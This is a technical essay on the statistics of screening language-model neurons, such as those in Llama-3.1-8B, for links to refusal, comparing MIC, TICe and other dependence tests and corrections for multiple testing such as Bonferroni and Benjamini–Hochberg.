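A neuron with 0.20 bits of information about refusal predicts it correctly on about 76% of prompts, if its errors are equally common in both directions. With 0.020 bits, the figure is 58%. So a screen with 100 prompts can find only very good single predictors, while one with 1,000 prompts can also find fairly weak ones.

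The approximation is rough this far into the tail. The exact p-value is easy to calculate for a neuron whose activation is high on exactly 50 of 100 prompts. If 38 of the 50 refused prompts are among the high ones, the score is 0.205 bits. The approximation gives $p = 9.8 \times 10^{-8}$, which is just low enough, but the exact value is $3.2 \times 10^{-7}$, which is too high. To pass with the exact p-value, the neuron would need 39 of the 50, which gives a score of 0.24 bits.

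Choosing the grid after seeing the data raises the significance thresholds further. If the search can place one column boundary anywhere that leaves at least a tenth of the prompts on each side, the two-column thresholds rise to about 0.27 and 0.027 bits. MIC searches more widely, so its threshold has to come from simulation.

$R$ shuffles can't give a p-value below $1/(R+1)$, so reaching the Bonferroni level takes at least 9,175,039 null scores. With exactly that many, a neuron passes only if its score exceeds all of them. One processor can compute these null scores in 9.4 hours using TICe at 1,000 inputs, and the same scores can be reused for every neuron without tied activations. Shuffling separately for each neuron would require 4.2 trillion scores and take one processor about 490 years.

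### Shuffling the labels once for every neuron

The Bonferroni correction stays valid when neurons are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary. If a model contained ten exact copies of every neuron, only a tenth of the tests would be distinct, and the right p-value threshold would be about ten times higher than the one Bonferroni gives.

The Westfall–Young procedure adjusts for this without anyone having to estimate the correlations. The researcher shuffles the labels once, scores every neuron against the same shuffled labels, and records only the highest score. After $R$ shuffles, a neuron's corrected p-value is

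$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of recorded maxima at least as high as its real score}}{R+1}.$$

Identical neurons get identical scores on every shuffle, so duplicates don't raise the maximum. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) proves that as the number of tests grows, the procedure has as much power as an "oracle" threshold, which a researcher could set only by knowing the true distribution. The proof assumes that the tests depend on each other mainly within blocks and that few relationships are real. It's unclear whether neurons form such blocks, because all the layers read from and write to the same hidden state. If they don't, the procedure may lose some power, but it still controls false positives as long as the shuffle is appropriate.

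The gain over Bonferroni is probably modest. Even if every neuron had ten copies, the two-by-two threshold at 100 prompts would fall only from 0.20 to 0.17 bits. Ninety-nine shuffles are enough for a corrected p-value of 0.01, but each requires a pass over the whole model. At 28 minutes per pass with TICe, 99 shuffles take 47 hours on one processor, and 1,000 take 20 days.

Recording the highest raw score works only if all the neurons have the same null distribution, and sparse-autoencoder features don't. A feature active on 10 of 200 prompts can't score above 0.052 when half the prompts are refusals, so it could never exceed a maximum set by features that are active more often. For such features, the researcher should first convert each score to a p-value, using a null table for features with the same number of active prompts, and then record the lowest p-value from each shuffle.

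### Accepting a known share of false positives

The Bonferroni correction is designed to avoid even one false positive, which is a demanding goal for a list of neurons that somebody will test again. In a worked example from the University of Helsinki course notes *HDS2 FDR*, it detects only 27 of 100 real effects, and controlling the false discovery rate instead would detect more.

The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995). The researcher sorts the $M$ p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/M$. The first $k$ neurons form the list. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which applies the procedure to permutation tests of language models' preferences, writes it as an adjusted p-value for the $i$-th test in the sorted list:

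$$q_{(i)} = \min_{j \ge i} \frac{p_{(j)}\,M}{j}.$$

The list then consists of all the neurons with $q$ at or below 0.05.

The p-value threshold is therefore 5% of the share of neurons on the list. If 1,000 of the 458,752 neurons are on it, the threshold is $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, a thousand times higher than Bonferroni's. A behaviour that involves many neurons is easier to screen for this way than one that involves a handful, because each strong relationship raises the threshold and so lets weaker ones pass.

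The original proof assumed that the tests were independent. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended it to tests with positive regression dependency. Roughly, this means that when one unrelated neuron scores high by chance, high scores for other neurons must not become less likely. The lecture notes *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* point out that the extended result also doesn't need continuous test statistics, which helps here because p-values from shuffles can only be multiples of $1/(R+1)$.

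Positive dependency is plausible for neurons, since two neurons with similar activations will match a random set of labels about equally well, but it is hard to verify for hundreds of thousands of them. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure works under any dependence because it divides the threshold by $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1M$, which is 13.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. This makes it stricter than Bonferroni for a list of 13 or fewer neurons.

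Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, chose this correction for a screen of living neurons. They tested 6,320 directed connections between 80 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and allowed a false discovery rate of 10%. Their p-values came from overlapping stretches of the same recordings and from one shared model, so they couldn't say how the tests depended on each other. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix p-values that are already wrong. In their data, treating the observations as independent would have overstated significance by a factor of three, so they corrected for that separately.

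The next table compares the procedures for the 458,752 neurons. The scores are for a two-by-two grid drawn in advance. The times are for computing the smallest usable set of null scores with TICe at 1,000 inputs on one processor.

| Procedure | p-value needed | Bits needed with 100 prompts | Bits needed with 1,000 prompts | Fewest null scores | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 1,000 neurons listed | $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.11 | 0.011 | 9,175 | 34 seconds |
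| Benjamini–Yekutieli, 1,000 neurons listed | $8.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.14 | 0.014 | 125,000 | 8 minutes |
| Bonferroni | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.20 | 0.020 | 9.2 million | 9.4 hours |
| Westfall–Young, 99 shuffles | depends on the correlations | 0.20 or less | 0.020 or less | 45 million | 47 hours |

It is better to use at least ten times the minimum for the first three, so that the threshold doesn't depend on one or two extreme null scores.

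A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over many hypothetical repetitions of the screen, so a single list can contain a much higher proportion of false positives. If no neuron is related to the behaviour, every neuron listed is a false positive, and the procedure controls only how often the screen lists any. With correlated neurons, 19 such screens out of 20 might list none and the other might list several hundred. Running the whole screen on a few dozen shuffled label sets, at 28 minutes each, would show whether long lists of false positives are a realistic risk for the model being screened.

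### Results from biology and from MICtools

When Reshef and colleagues introduced MIC, they controlled the false discovery rate at 5%. Their largest data set recorded the abundance of 6,696 groups of gut bacteria in mice, giving 22,414,860 pairs to test. They found 9,472 significant pairs, or about one in 2,400, of which about 470 should be false. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, this many significant pairs corresponds to a p-value threshold of $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$. Relationships found with MIC can therefore remain significant after correction for far more tests than a neuron screen involves, if enough of the relationships are strong.

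However, 312 of the 500 strongest nonlinear relationships between gut bacteria were affected by a factor that the experimenters had recorded, such as the mouse's diet or sex. One kind of bacterium might thrive on a fatty diet and another on a plant-based one, so the two would rarely be abundant together even if neither affected the other. Their abundances really are related, so these relationships are not false positives, and no correction for multiple tests will remove them. For the same reason, no correction will remove a neuron that detects harmful prompts from a list of refusal neurons.

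The yeast data had the opposite problem, with only 24 time points. Reshef and colleagues looked for genes whose activity changed over time, and only 5% of the 6,223 genes were significant at a false discovery rate of 5%. At a rate of 15%, the share rose to 16%, or roughly 1,000 genes. A later study with more time points also identified 68% of these genes.

This is mildly encouraging for anyone who relaxes the rate in a small screen. But the 68% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all yeast genes the later study identified, because some genes in a random list would match too.

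MICtools, a program by Albanese and colleagues, tests pairs with TICe, corrects for the number of tests, and then ranks the pairs that pass by MICe. It gets its null distribution from 200,000 shuffles. Computing MICe only for the pairs that pass saves time, because MICe needs slower settings to give a good ranking.

MICtools offers several corrections. Albanese and colleagues used Storey's q-value, a variant of Benjamini–Hochberg that estimates how many pairs are unrelated. P-values of unrelated pairs spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of related pairs collect near 0. The number of high p-values therefore reveals the share of unrelated pairs, $\pi_0$, and the q-value is

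$$q(p_i) = \min_{h \ge p_i} \frac{\pi_0\, M h}{\text{number of p-values} \le h}.$$

This gains almost nothing over Benjamini–Hochberg if 99% of neurons are unrelated to the behaviour, but if half are related, it doubles the p-value threshold for a list of the same length.

To test the procedure, Albanese and colleagues simulated data sets of 60,000 pairs, 600 of which had a real relationship. These relationships took one of six shapes, with noise ranging from almost none to overwhelming. They made 20 data sets for each of five sample sizes. The false discovery rate stayed close to the intended 5% throughout. Power, the share of real relationships found, rose from about 25% with 25 samples to 75% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000. With 100 samples, a typical list would therefore have contained about 450 real pairs and 24 false ones. In a second set of simulations with 100 samples, power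 increased as they raised the proportion of pairs with a real relationship from 1% to 50%, as expected, since the threshold grows with the list.

They also tried MICtools on plankton measurements from 139 ocean water samples. At a false discovery rate of 1%, MICtools linked 279 groups of microbes to water temperature and 287 to oxygen. Spearman's correlation found 194 and 191, almost all of which MICtools also found. There is no independent record of which links are real, so the extra ones show only that MICtools is sensitive to shapes of relationship that Spearman's correlation misses.

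A neuron screen needs more than 200,000 shuffles, because that many can't give a p-value below $5 \times 10^{-6}$. No neuron in Llama-3.1-8B could then pass Bonferroni, and none would pass Benjamini–Hochberg unless at least 46 neurons beat every shuffled score. If a behaviour depended on only 20 neurons, the screen would find none of them, however strong their relationships were. Ten million shuffles solve this problem and take about ten hours. MICtools also pools the shuffles of all pairs into one null distribution, so sparse features need a separate run for each number of active prompts.

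### Two screens of artificial networks

Corrected screens of artificial neurons are still uncommon. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for neurons that respond to a single concept in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it hospital emergency department records and four outcomes to predict, such as death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. They used diagnosis codes as the concepts and computed the mutual information between each of the 2,304 neurons and each code.

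Knauer and Rodner derived their null distributions mathematically instead of shuffling. Their first p-value is the share of neurons that have at least as much mutual information with the code as the neuron in question. Their second is based on the neuron's selectivity $s$ for the code, which is the negative logarithm of the first p-value for that code divided by the sum of the negative logarithms for all $C$ codes. This second p-value is $(1-s)^{C-1}$, the probability of a selectivity of at least $s$ if the $C$ logarithms were independent and the neuron had no preference. They multiplied the smaller of the two p-values by $2NC$, where $N$ is the number of neurons, as a Bonferroni correction.

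For each outcome, they reported the neuron and code that best combined the two measures. Two of the four results were significant. A neuron in the last layer had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations (corrected $p = 2.1 \times 10^{-6}$), and a neuron in layer 8 had a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents ($p = 0.0057$). The other two had p-values of 0.89 and 1.00.

The first p-value could not have contributed to these results, because it can't be lower than $1/N$, and multiplying it by $2NC$ gives at least $2C$, which is always above 1. One non-significant neuron had the highest mutual information with its code of all 2,304 neurons and still ended up with $p = 1.00$. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that significance depends entirely on selectivity, and that their formulas treat scores as independent although neurons share layers and the diagnosis codes form a hierarchy.

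A more basic problem with ranking neurons against each other is that one always comes first, whether thousands are related to the code or none are. Shuffling the diagnosis codes across patients would have directly tested whether the highest score was more than chance, while preserving the correlations between neurons.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a different approach, model-X knockoffs. The researcher creates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of every feature without using the labels. Swapping any feature with its own knockoff must leave the joint distribution of features and knockoffs unchanged. A feature that adds no information about the label beyond the other features is then equally likely to look more or less important than its knockoff.

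The experiment used 4,096 film-review sentences and an autoencoder with 32,768 features, trained on one layer of the small model Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation and fitted a logistic regression that predicted positive or negative sentiment from the features and their knockoffs together. A feature's score $W$ was the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's. The number of features with $W$ below $-t$ estimates how many unrelated ones have $W$ above $t$, and Enkhbayar chose the lowest $t$ at which

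$$\frac{1 + \text{number with } W \le -t}{\text{number with } W \ge t} \le 0.1.$$

This selected 129 features at a target false discovery rate of 10%, so about 13 of them should be false.

The guarantee holds only if the knockoffs match the full distribution of the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariances. Unlike autoencoder features, Gaussian copies have no spike at zero and can be negative. This makes them easy to tell from the originals, and the true error rate is unknown. A simulation with artificial labels, where the experimenter decides which features matter, could have measured it.

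Knockoffs also test for something narrower than MIC does, namely whether a feature has information about the label that the other features lack. If two features carry the same information, both may fail the knockoff test, while MIC would find both. An unselected feature may therefore be redundant, or just too weak to detect with this sample, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the features are noise or spurious doesn't follow.

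The method is also hard to scale. Enkhbayar's version needs more inputs than features, so screening all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B at once would take more than 458,752 prompts. Screening one layer of 14,336 neurons would be more realistic where labels are easy to get.

### Confirming the neurons on the list

After any of these corrections, the scores of the neurons on the list are still too high on average, because a neuron gets onto the list partly through its real relationship with the behaviour and partly through luck. Suppose many neurons truly predict refusal with 70% accuracy, which corresponds to 0.12 bits. With 100 prompts, passing Bonferroni on a two-by-two grid takes about 78 correct predictions, and roughly one in twenty of these neurons will pass by luck. Every neuron that passes will therefore appear to have an accuracy of about 78% or more and a score of at least 0.24 bits,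 twice the true value. Brain researchers had the same problem when non-independent analyses produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes.

The remedy is to measure the selected neurons again on prompts that weren't used to select them. It's best to keep the grid found on the first prompts and count how many new prompts fall in each cell. Without a new search, the only upward bias is that of a fixed grid, which is 0.007 bits for a two-by-two grid and 100 prompts, and the researcher can subtract it.

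Held-out prompts can also greatly reduce the number of tests that need correction. With 1,000 prompts, the researcher could rank all the neurons on the first 500, keep the top 200 without computing any p-values, and test only those 200 on the other 500. The Bonferroni level is then 0.05/200, and a neuron needs 0.019 bits on a fixed two-by-two grid, about the same as the 0.020 bits it would need if the whole model were tested on all 1,000 prompts. Each candidate can have its own 3,999 shuffles, which handles tied activations and takes less than an hour in total with TICe. But a neuron must reach the top 200 on half the data, so some neurons with real but weak links will be missed.

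Prompts from the same template or matched pair belong in the same half, because the two halves must not share near-copies of a prompt. If a neuron passes, its relationship with the behaviour extends to new prompts of the same kind, and its new score is a fair estimate of the strength of that relationship. But a neuron that only detects harmful content could still pass.

To find out whether the neuron contributes to the behaviour, the researcher has to change its activation and run the model again. Arora and colleagues did this on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", using a neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that their gradient method had ranked highly. They changed only this neuron, multiplying its activation by factors from 0 to 2. On most of the questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example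 from Austin to Texas. When they changed six groups of neurons on the Dallas question, five groups altered the top answer, but the one that supposedly represented the idea of a state did not.

Setting a neuron to zero may put the network in a condition that never arises in normal use, which alone may change the model's behaviour. Replacing the activation with its average over many prompts is usually a milder change. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) instead changes the input until the neuron's activation falls, so that the network only passes through states it can reach. Bleher tried this only on tiny networks with two inputs. Changing the input also affects other neurons that respond to it, so the result is less clearly due to the chosen neuron than when the researcher changes that neuron directly.

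For a yes-or-no behaviour, the researcher can count the prompts on which the answer flips. If the change has no consistent effect, flips from refusing to complying should be as common as flips the other way. With 200 candidates and a Bonferroni correction, 13 flips all in the same direction are just enough to be significant, since $2/2^{13} = 0.00024$ is below the threshold of $0.05/200 = 0.00025$. Making the same change to randomly chosen neurons from the same layer with similar activations is a useful control. If these neurons flip as many answers, the behaviour is easy to disturb and the screened neuron has no special role in it.

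A neuron may take part in the behaviour even if removing it changes nothing, because other pathways in the network can compensate, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes. A researcher who finds no effect from changing single neurons should therefore try changing all the listed neurons together, and compare the result with the effect of changing random groups of the same size.

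## Which real relationships the test misses, and which other tests find them

Follow-up experiments can remove false positives from a screen's list, but they can't recover neurons the screen missed. The number of missed neurons depends on the power of the test, and critics questioned MIC's power within weeks of the 2011 paper. They compared MIC with other tests on artificial data, where they knew which variables were related.

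### Where MIC loses and where it wins

Simon and Tibshirani compared MIC with Pearson's correlation and with distance correlation, which uses the distances between data points instead of a grid. They added increasing amounts of noise to each of eight relationships (a line, a parabola, a cubic, a fourth root, a step, a circle and two sine waves) and estimated power from 500 simulations. Distance correlation was more powerful than MIC for every relationship except the faster sine wave, which has eight periods. Pearson's correlation was also more powerful than MIC for the straight line.

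Gorfine, Heller and Heller, in another comment on the 2011 paper, used samples of only 50 points and added their own HHG test, which is based on ranks of distances. They generated 1,000 data sets per relationship and tested at the 5% level. The table shows each test's power at a noise level of about 0.64 (an R² of about 0.36).

| Relationship, 50 points | Distance correlation | MIC | HHG |
|---|---|---|---|
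| Line | 0.998 | 0.895 | 0.980 |
| Exponential curve | 0.944 | 0.626 | 0.892 |
| Steeper exponential curve | 0.471 | 0.166 | 0.573 |
| Parabola | 0.589 | 0.471 | 0.817 |
| Narrow spike | 0.645 | 0.261 | 0.591 |
| Sine wave with four periods | 0.128 | 0.229 | 0.113 |
| Cosine wave with three and a half periods | 0.068 | 0.293 | 0.106 |

MIC was more powerful than distance correlation for six of the 21 relationships tested, all of which oscillate. Its advantage for waves was much larger without noise. It then detected every four-period sine wave, while distance correlation detected 32% of them.

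For some relationships that aren't functions, one test almost always detects the dependence and another rarely or never does. With 100 points spread evenly over a diamond, HHG detected the dependence 99% of the time, distance correlation 16% and MIC 7%, barely above the 5% expected by chance. Even with 600 points, MIC detected it only 21% of the time. A neuron would produce a diamond if its activation varied widely on prompts with middling behaviour scores and little at either extreme. With 100 points on a circle, MIC and HHG always detected the dependence, and distance correlation never did.

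Kinney and Atwal tested five relationships using 320 points, with 25 noise levels and 500 data sets for each. MIC had relatively low power for every relationship except the sine wave. The nearest-neighbour estimator of mutual information with 20 neighbours did best or nearly best for every relationship except the line. It was weaker with one or six neighbours.

MIC was also less powerful than the unnormalised mutual information of the grid it selects, but only for the circle and the checkerboard. Near the noise level at which these patterns become hard to see, the best grid sometimes has two rows or columns and sometimes more. The number MIC divides the mutual information by therefore changes from sample to sample, which adds noise to the score. For a yes-or-no behaviour such as refusal, this number is always 1, so dropping the division wouldn't help the screen.

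These results count against screening neurons with MIC at its default settings. If a neuron becomes steadily more active as refusal becomes more likely, the relationship resembles the line or one of the exponential curves, where MIC does worse than other tests. MIC does better when one variable rises and falls several times as the other increases, and it's hard to see why many neurons would behave that way.

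### Whether low power means more false positives

Simon and Tibshirani concluded that MIC "will produce too many false positives" in large exploratory analyses. Reshef and colleagues replied in 2013 that, with correct cut-offs, low power makes the test miss weak relationships but doesn't raise its false positive rate.

Both claims can be true, because one is about the share of accepted neurons that are unrelated to the behaviour, and the other is about the share of unrelated neurons that are accepted. Suppose 500 of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons are related to a behaviour, and the researcher accepts every neuron with p below $10^{-4}$. About 46 unrelated neurons will pass, whatever the test's power. A test with less power finds fewer of the 500, so the unrelated neurons make up a larger share of its list.

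Controlling the false discovery rate instead keeps the share of false positives at 5%, but the weaker test then misses many more related neurons. Because its list is short, the threshold becomes stricter, which shortens the list further. The lower half of the table shows the effect, assuming scores are roughly normally distributed and vary equally for related and unrelated neurons.

| | Power of 0.8 at the $10^{-4}$ level | Power of 0.2 at the $10^{-4}$ level |
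|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed at $10^{-4}$: real neurons found | 400 | 100 |
| Threshold fixed at $10^{-4}$: false positives | 46 | 46 |
| Threshold fixed at $10^{-4}$: false share of the list | 10% | 31% |
| False discovery rate of 5%: real neurons found | about 370 | about 26 |
| False discovery rate of 5%: false positives | about 19 | about 1 |

Simon and Tibshirani's warning therefore applies to a screen with a fixed threshold. A proper correction limits false positives to the rate the researcher chose, but the screen may then miss nearly all the neurons of interest.

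In a 2012 discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, the inventors accepted that MIC was less powerful than distance correlation and HHG, but wrote that this was "not crippling" because MIC had still found plenty of meaningful relationships in real data. Gorfine objected in the same discussion that giving equal scores to equally noisy relationships does not help someone whose test detects very little. The inventors' answer is reasonable for data with thousands of strong relationships, but Gorfine's objection is stronger if a behaviour depends on a few dozen neurons with modest individual effects.

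### What TICe gains

MIC's inventors later developed TICe, which adds up the scores for all grid sizes instead of keeping only the highest. Reshef, Reshef and colleagues compared it with ten other statistics in 2015 and published the final version in 2018 as *An Empirical Study of the Maximal and Total Information Coefficients*. They used Simon and Tibshirani's eight relationships, with 500 points per data set, and estimated each statistic's power at the 5% significance level. In the 2015 version, they tested each relationship at 100 noise levels, from no noise to an R² of about 0.003, with 1,000 data sets at each level. Unlike the earlier critics, they searched for the settings that gave each statistic the most power.

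There is no single correct way to average power over eight shapes, so they used several. One is the area under the curve of power against noise. Another is the R² at which a test reaches 50% power, averaged over the relationships, where a lower value is better. This average depends heavily on the hardest shapes, so they repeated it without the fast sine wave and the circle. The 2015 version gives these rankings of the 11 statistics, with the default version of MIC as a twelfth entry:

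| Test | Rank by area under the power curve | Rank by R² needed for 50% power | Same, without the fast sine wave and circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| S^DDP | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| TICe | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Distance correlation | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| HHG | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Maximal correlation | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| MICe | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Pearson's correlation | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| MIC, best settings | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Nearest-neighbour estimator | 11 | 7 | 10 |
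| MIC, default settings | 12 | 8 | 11 |

Some of the statisticians who developed HHG also developed S^DDP, which resembles TICe. It sums the mutual information over many grids whose lines are set by the data points, without normalizing it. Its most powerful version is too slow for a neuron screen because testing one pair with 1,000 points takes about two minutes.

The last column is probably the best guide for neurons, because their relationships to behaviour are unlikely to look like circles or fast waves. TICe ranks second there, and distance correlation rises from tenth to third. Better settings also improve the original MIC, but not enough to bring it close to the leading tests.

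TICe's inventors ran this comparison and tuned the settings on the same eight relationships they used for the ranking, though they got similar results on 160 randomly chosen functions. Independent work by Luedtke and Tran also supports summing. They averaged over grid sizes instead of taking the maximum, and in simulations with 2,000 points and 60 noise levels, their version was more powerful than MIC for many relationships. Distance correlation was still slightly more powerful in general.

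TICe is worse than distance correlation at detecting straight-line relationships. It may also do badly when a relationship is confined to a small part of the data, a case that Reshef and colleagues mention but didn't test. This case matters for neurons because Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect at extreme activations.

Suppose the model refused half of 1,000 prompts. One neuron is strongly active on 30 prompts, all of which the model refused, and the order of its other activations is unrelated to refusal. The chance that an unrelated neuron's top 30 prompts would all be refused is about 1 in 1.7 billion. A column boundary just below the top 30 gives 0.031 bits of mutual information, enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold for a two-by-two grid drawn in advance. A boundary at the median gives 0.0007 bits, and six equal columns give 0.003, both about what chance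 would add on those grids. Only some of the grids in TICe's sum can place a boundary near the top 30, and the others weaken the signal. For neurons like this, it is better to choose a cut-off in advance, such as the 97th percentile, and test it separately.

### How the other tests work

Distance correlation starts from the idea that if two variables are related, prompts with similar activations should tend to have similar behaviour. For every two prompts $i$ and $j$, take the distance between their activations. Subtract the average distance for prompt $i$ and the average for prompt $j$, add the overall average, and call the result $A_{ij}$. Do the same for the behaviour variable to get $B_{ij}$. Then

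$$\text{dCor}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^2\,\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}^2}}.$$

With unlimited data, distance correlation is zero only if the variables are independent. It is 0.52 for the earlier U-shaped neuron, whose Pearson correlation with the rating is zero. A straight line scores 1, so the measure detects curves but favours lines. It detects waves poorly, because two prompts one period apart have the same behaviour score even though their activations are far apart. For a yes-or-no label, it depends on whether refused and answered prompts are further apart in activation than prompts with the same label.

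Unlike MIC, distance correlation changes if the researcher takes the logarithm of the activations, and its null distribution differs from neuron to neuron. Replacing the values with their ranks solves both problems when there are no ties, and one null table can then be used for every neuron in the model. Formulas can also replace shuffling for calculating p-values. In two sets of simulations in *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation* (2025), the rejection rates at the 5% level from a formula and from 499 shuffles differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. This doesn't show that the formula is accurate for p-values near $10^{-7}$.

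HHG also uses distances, but it looks at the neighbourhood of each data point. For every ordered pair of prompts $i$ and $j$, it sorts the remaining prompts into a two-by-two table. The rows record whether a prompt's activation is closer to $i$'s than $j$'s is, and the columns record the same for behaviour. HHG computes the usual chi-square statistic for each table and adds them up. With 1,000 prompts there are 999,000 tables. Because the tables cover neighbourhoods of every size around every point, the sum can detect circles and diamonds as well as curves. In small samples, HHG is weak at detecting noisy waves.

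The nearest-neighbour estimator finds the distance from each prompt to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the scatter plot. It then counts the prompts within that distance on the activation axis alone, $n_x$, and on the behaviour axis alone, $n_y$. If the variables are closely related, prompts that are near on one axis are usually near on the other as well, so the counts stay small. The estimate is

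$$\hat I = \psi(k) + \psi(n) - \big\langle \psi(n_x+1) + \psi(n_y+1)\big\rangle,$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm, and the angle brackets mean an average over prompts. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts the result to bits. No theory determines the best $k$, and the choice affects power a great deal. The standard version also assumes two continuous variables, so a yes-or-no label needs a modified one.

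Sourav Chatterjee's rank coefficient, introduced in 2021, is the simplest of these measures. Sort the prompts by activation and let $r_i$ be the rank of the $i$-th prompt's behaviour. Without ties,

$$\xi = 1 - \frac{3\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}|r_{i+1}-r_i|}{n^2-1}.$$

$\xi$ is close to 1 if behaviour is a smooth function of activation, because prompts with similar activations then have similar behaviour ranks, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. The calculation needs little more than a sort. Under independence, $\xi$ is approximately normal with variance $0.4/n$, so the researcher can get a p-value without shuffling the data.

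*On the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* (Shi, Drton and Han, 2020) proved that, in large samples, Chatterjee's coefficient $\xi$ is worse than three older rank tests at detecting weak dependence. It compares only neighbouring prompts, so it does not use the trend across the whole sample. For a weak linear relationship, $\xi$ grows with the square of the correlation, so detecting a correlation half as strong takes 16 times as many prompts, compared with four times as many for Pearson's correlation. *On boosting the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2021) showed that comparing each prompt with several neighbours recovers much of the lost power.

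The loss is easy to see with a yes-or-no label. Chatterjee's coefficient then depends only on how often the label changes when the prompts are sorted by activation. The earlier neuron had a high activation on 40 of 50 refused prompts and on 10 of 50 answered ones. An unrelated neuron would give about 50 changes, and this one typically gives about 33, for a p-value of roughly 0.00025. A two-by-two table with the boundary fixed at the median gives an exact p-value of $2.2 \times 10^{-9}$. After a Bonferroni correction for the whole model, the neuron would still be significant with the table but not with Chatterjee's coefficient.

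*Spectral analysis of large dimensional Chatterjee's rank correlation matrix* (2025) tests whether any variables in a large set are related. It finds that a statistic built from Chatterjee's coefficient is especially powerful for oscillating and W-shaped dependence. For one unusual kind of dependence, with 50 observations of 50 variables, that statistic had a power of 0.90, while every test that didn't use the coefficient had a power below 0.13.

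*Coverage correlation* (2025) compared six tests on samples of 1,000 points. Chatterjee's coefficient was the most powerful in some cases, but the paper's new measure did better in others, because Chatterjee's is designed for relationships in which one variable is a function of the other. *Differential Distance Correlation and Its Applications* (2025) tested six shapes of relationship using 100 points. Its new measure had about the same power as Chatterjee's coefficient, except on a damped wave, where it had more.

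For categorical behaviours, *Quantifying and testing dependence to categorical variables* (2025) compares a new test with distance correlation and three others, using 100 data points. All of them kept to the 5% false positive rate. None of these four papers reports results for MIC or TICe, so the 2018 study is still the best source on how they compare with other tests.

The paper on large correlation matrices also combines a test built on Chatterjee's coefficient with another rank-based test, using a Bonferroni correction for the two. The combination did nearly as well as the best single test on linear data and kept most of the advantage on the unusual dependence. A neuron screen could combine Spearman's correlation with TICe in the same way, by doubling the smaller of the two p-values. At the Bonferroni level for Llama-3.1-8B, the doubling reduces power about as much as losing 5% of the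 prompts would.

### Power at the levels a neuron screen needs

All the simulations above use a 5% significance level. A screen of Llama-3.1-8B needs p-values below about $10^{-4}$ to list 1,000 neurons at a false discovery rate of 5%, and below about $10^{-7}$ with a Bonferroni correction. To detect a straight-line relationship with an R² of 0.1 at 80% power, Pearson's correlation needs 76 inputs at the 5% level and 356 at the Bonferroni level.

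The ranking of the tests can change too. Suppose a neuron predicts refusal with about 63% accuracy, which is 0.05 bits, and the relationship is a simple threshold, so a grid with seven columns captures no more information than one with two. The extra columns only raise the scores that occur by chance. For grids drawn in advance, the chi-square approximation gives the number of prompts needed for 80% power:

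| Grid with two rows | 5% level | Bonferroni level for 458,752 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Two columns | 110 | 550 |
| Seven columns | 200 | 720 |

The larger grid needs 74% more prompts at the 5% level but only 31% more at the Bonferroni level. The disadvantage of flexible tests, which can detect complicated shapes, therefore shrinks as the threshold gets stricter, so studies at the 5% level may overstate it for a neuron screen. MIC and TICe also search for the best boundaries, so this calculation doesn't show exactly how many extra prompts they need.

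The best evidence from real data comes from the 2018 study, in which Reshef and colleagues applied their tests to 49,286 pairs of health, economic and social indicators from the World Health Organization, each measured in at least 50 countries. The Bonferroni threshold was about $10^{-6}$, which is less strict than the threshold for Llama-3.1-8B because it is roughly nine times as high.

| Test | Significant pairs with Bonferroni | Significant pairs at a false discovery rate of 5% |
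|---|---|---|
| HHG | 18,891 (38%) | 36,338 (74%) |
| S^DDP | 18,721 (38%) | 35,582 (72%) |
| Distance correlation | 17,783 (36%) | 34,992 (71%) |
| TICe | 17,630 (36%) | 34,465 (70%) |
| Pearson's correlation | 17,073 (35%) | 33,202 (67%) |
| Nearest-neighbour estimator | 15,326 (31%) | 30,477 (62%) |
| Maximal correlation | 4,324 (9%) | 29,042 (59%) |

Compared with TICe, HHG found 7% more pairs and Pearson's correlation only 3% fewer. Maximal correlation, the kind of score that *PCACE* uses to rank hidden units, was among the better tests in the simulations, but with Bonferroni correction it found less than a quarter as many pairs as TICe. This is probably because its flexible transformations of the two variables occasionally fit unrelated data very well. Those rare high scores matter little at the 5% level, but a strict threshold has to exceed them. Neuron screens that use maximal correlation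 with a strict threshold may therefore miss many real relationships.

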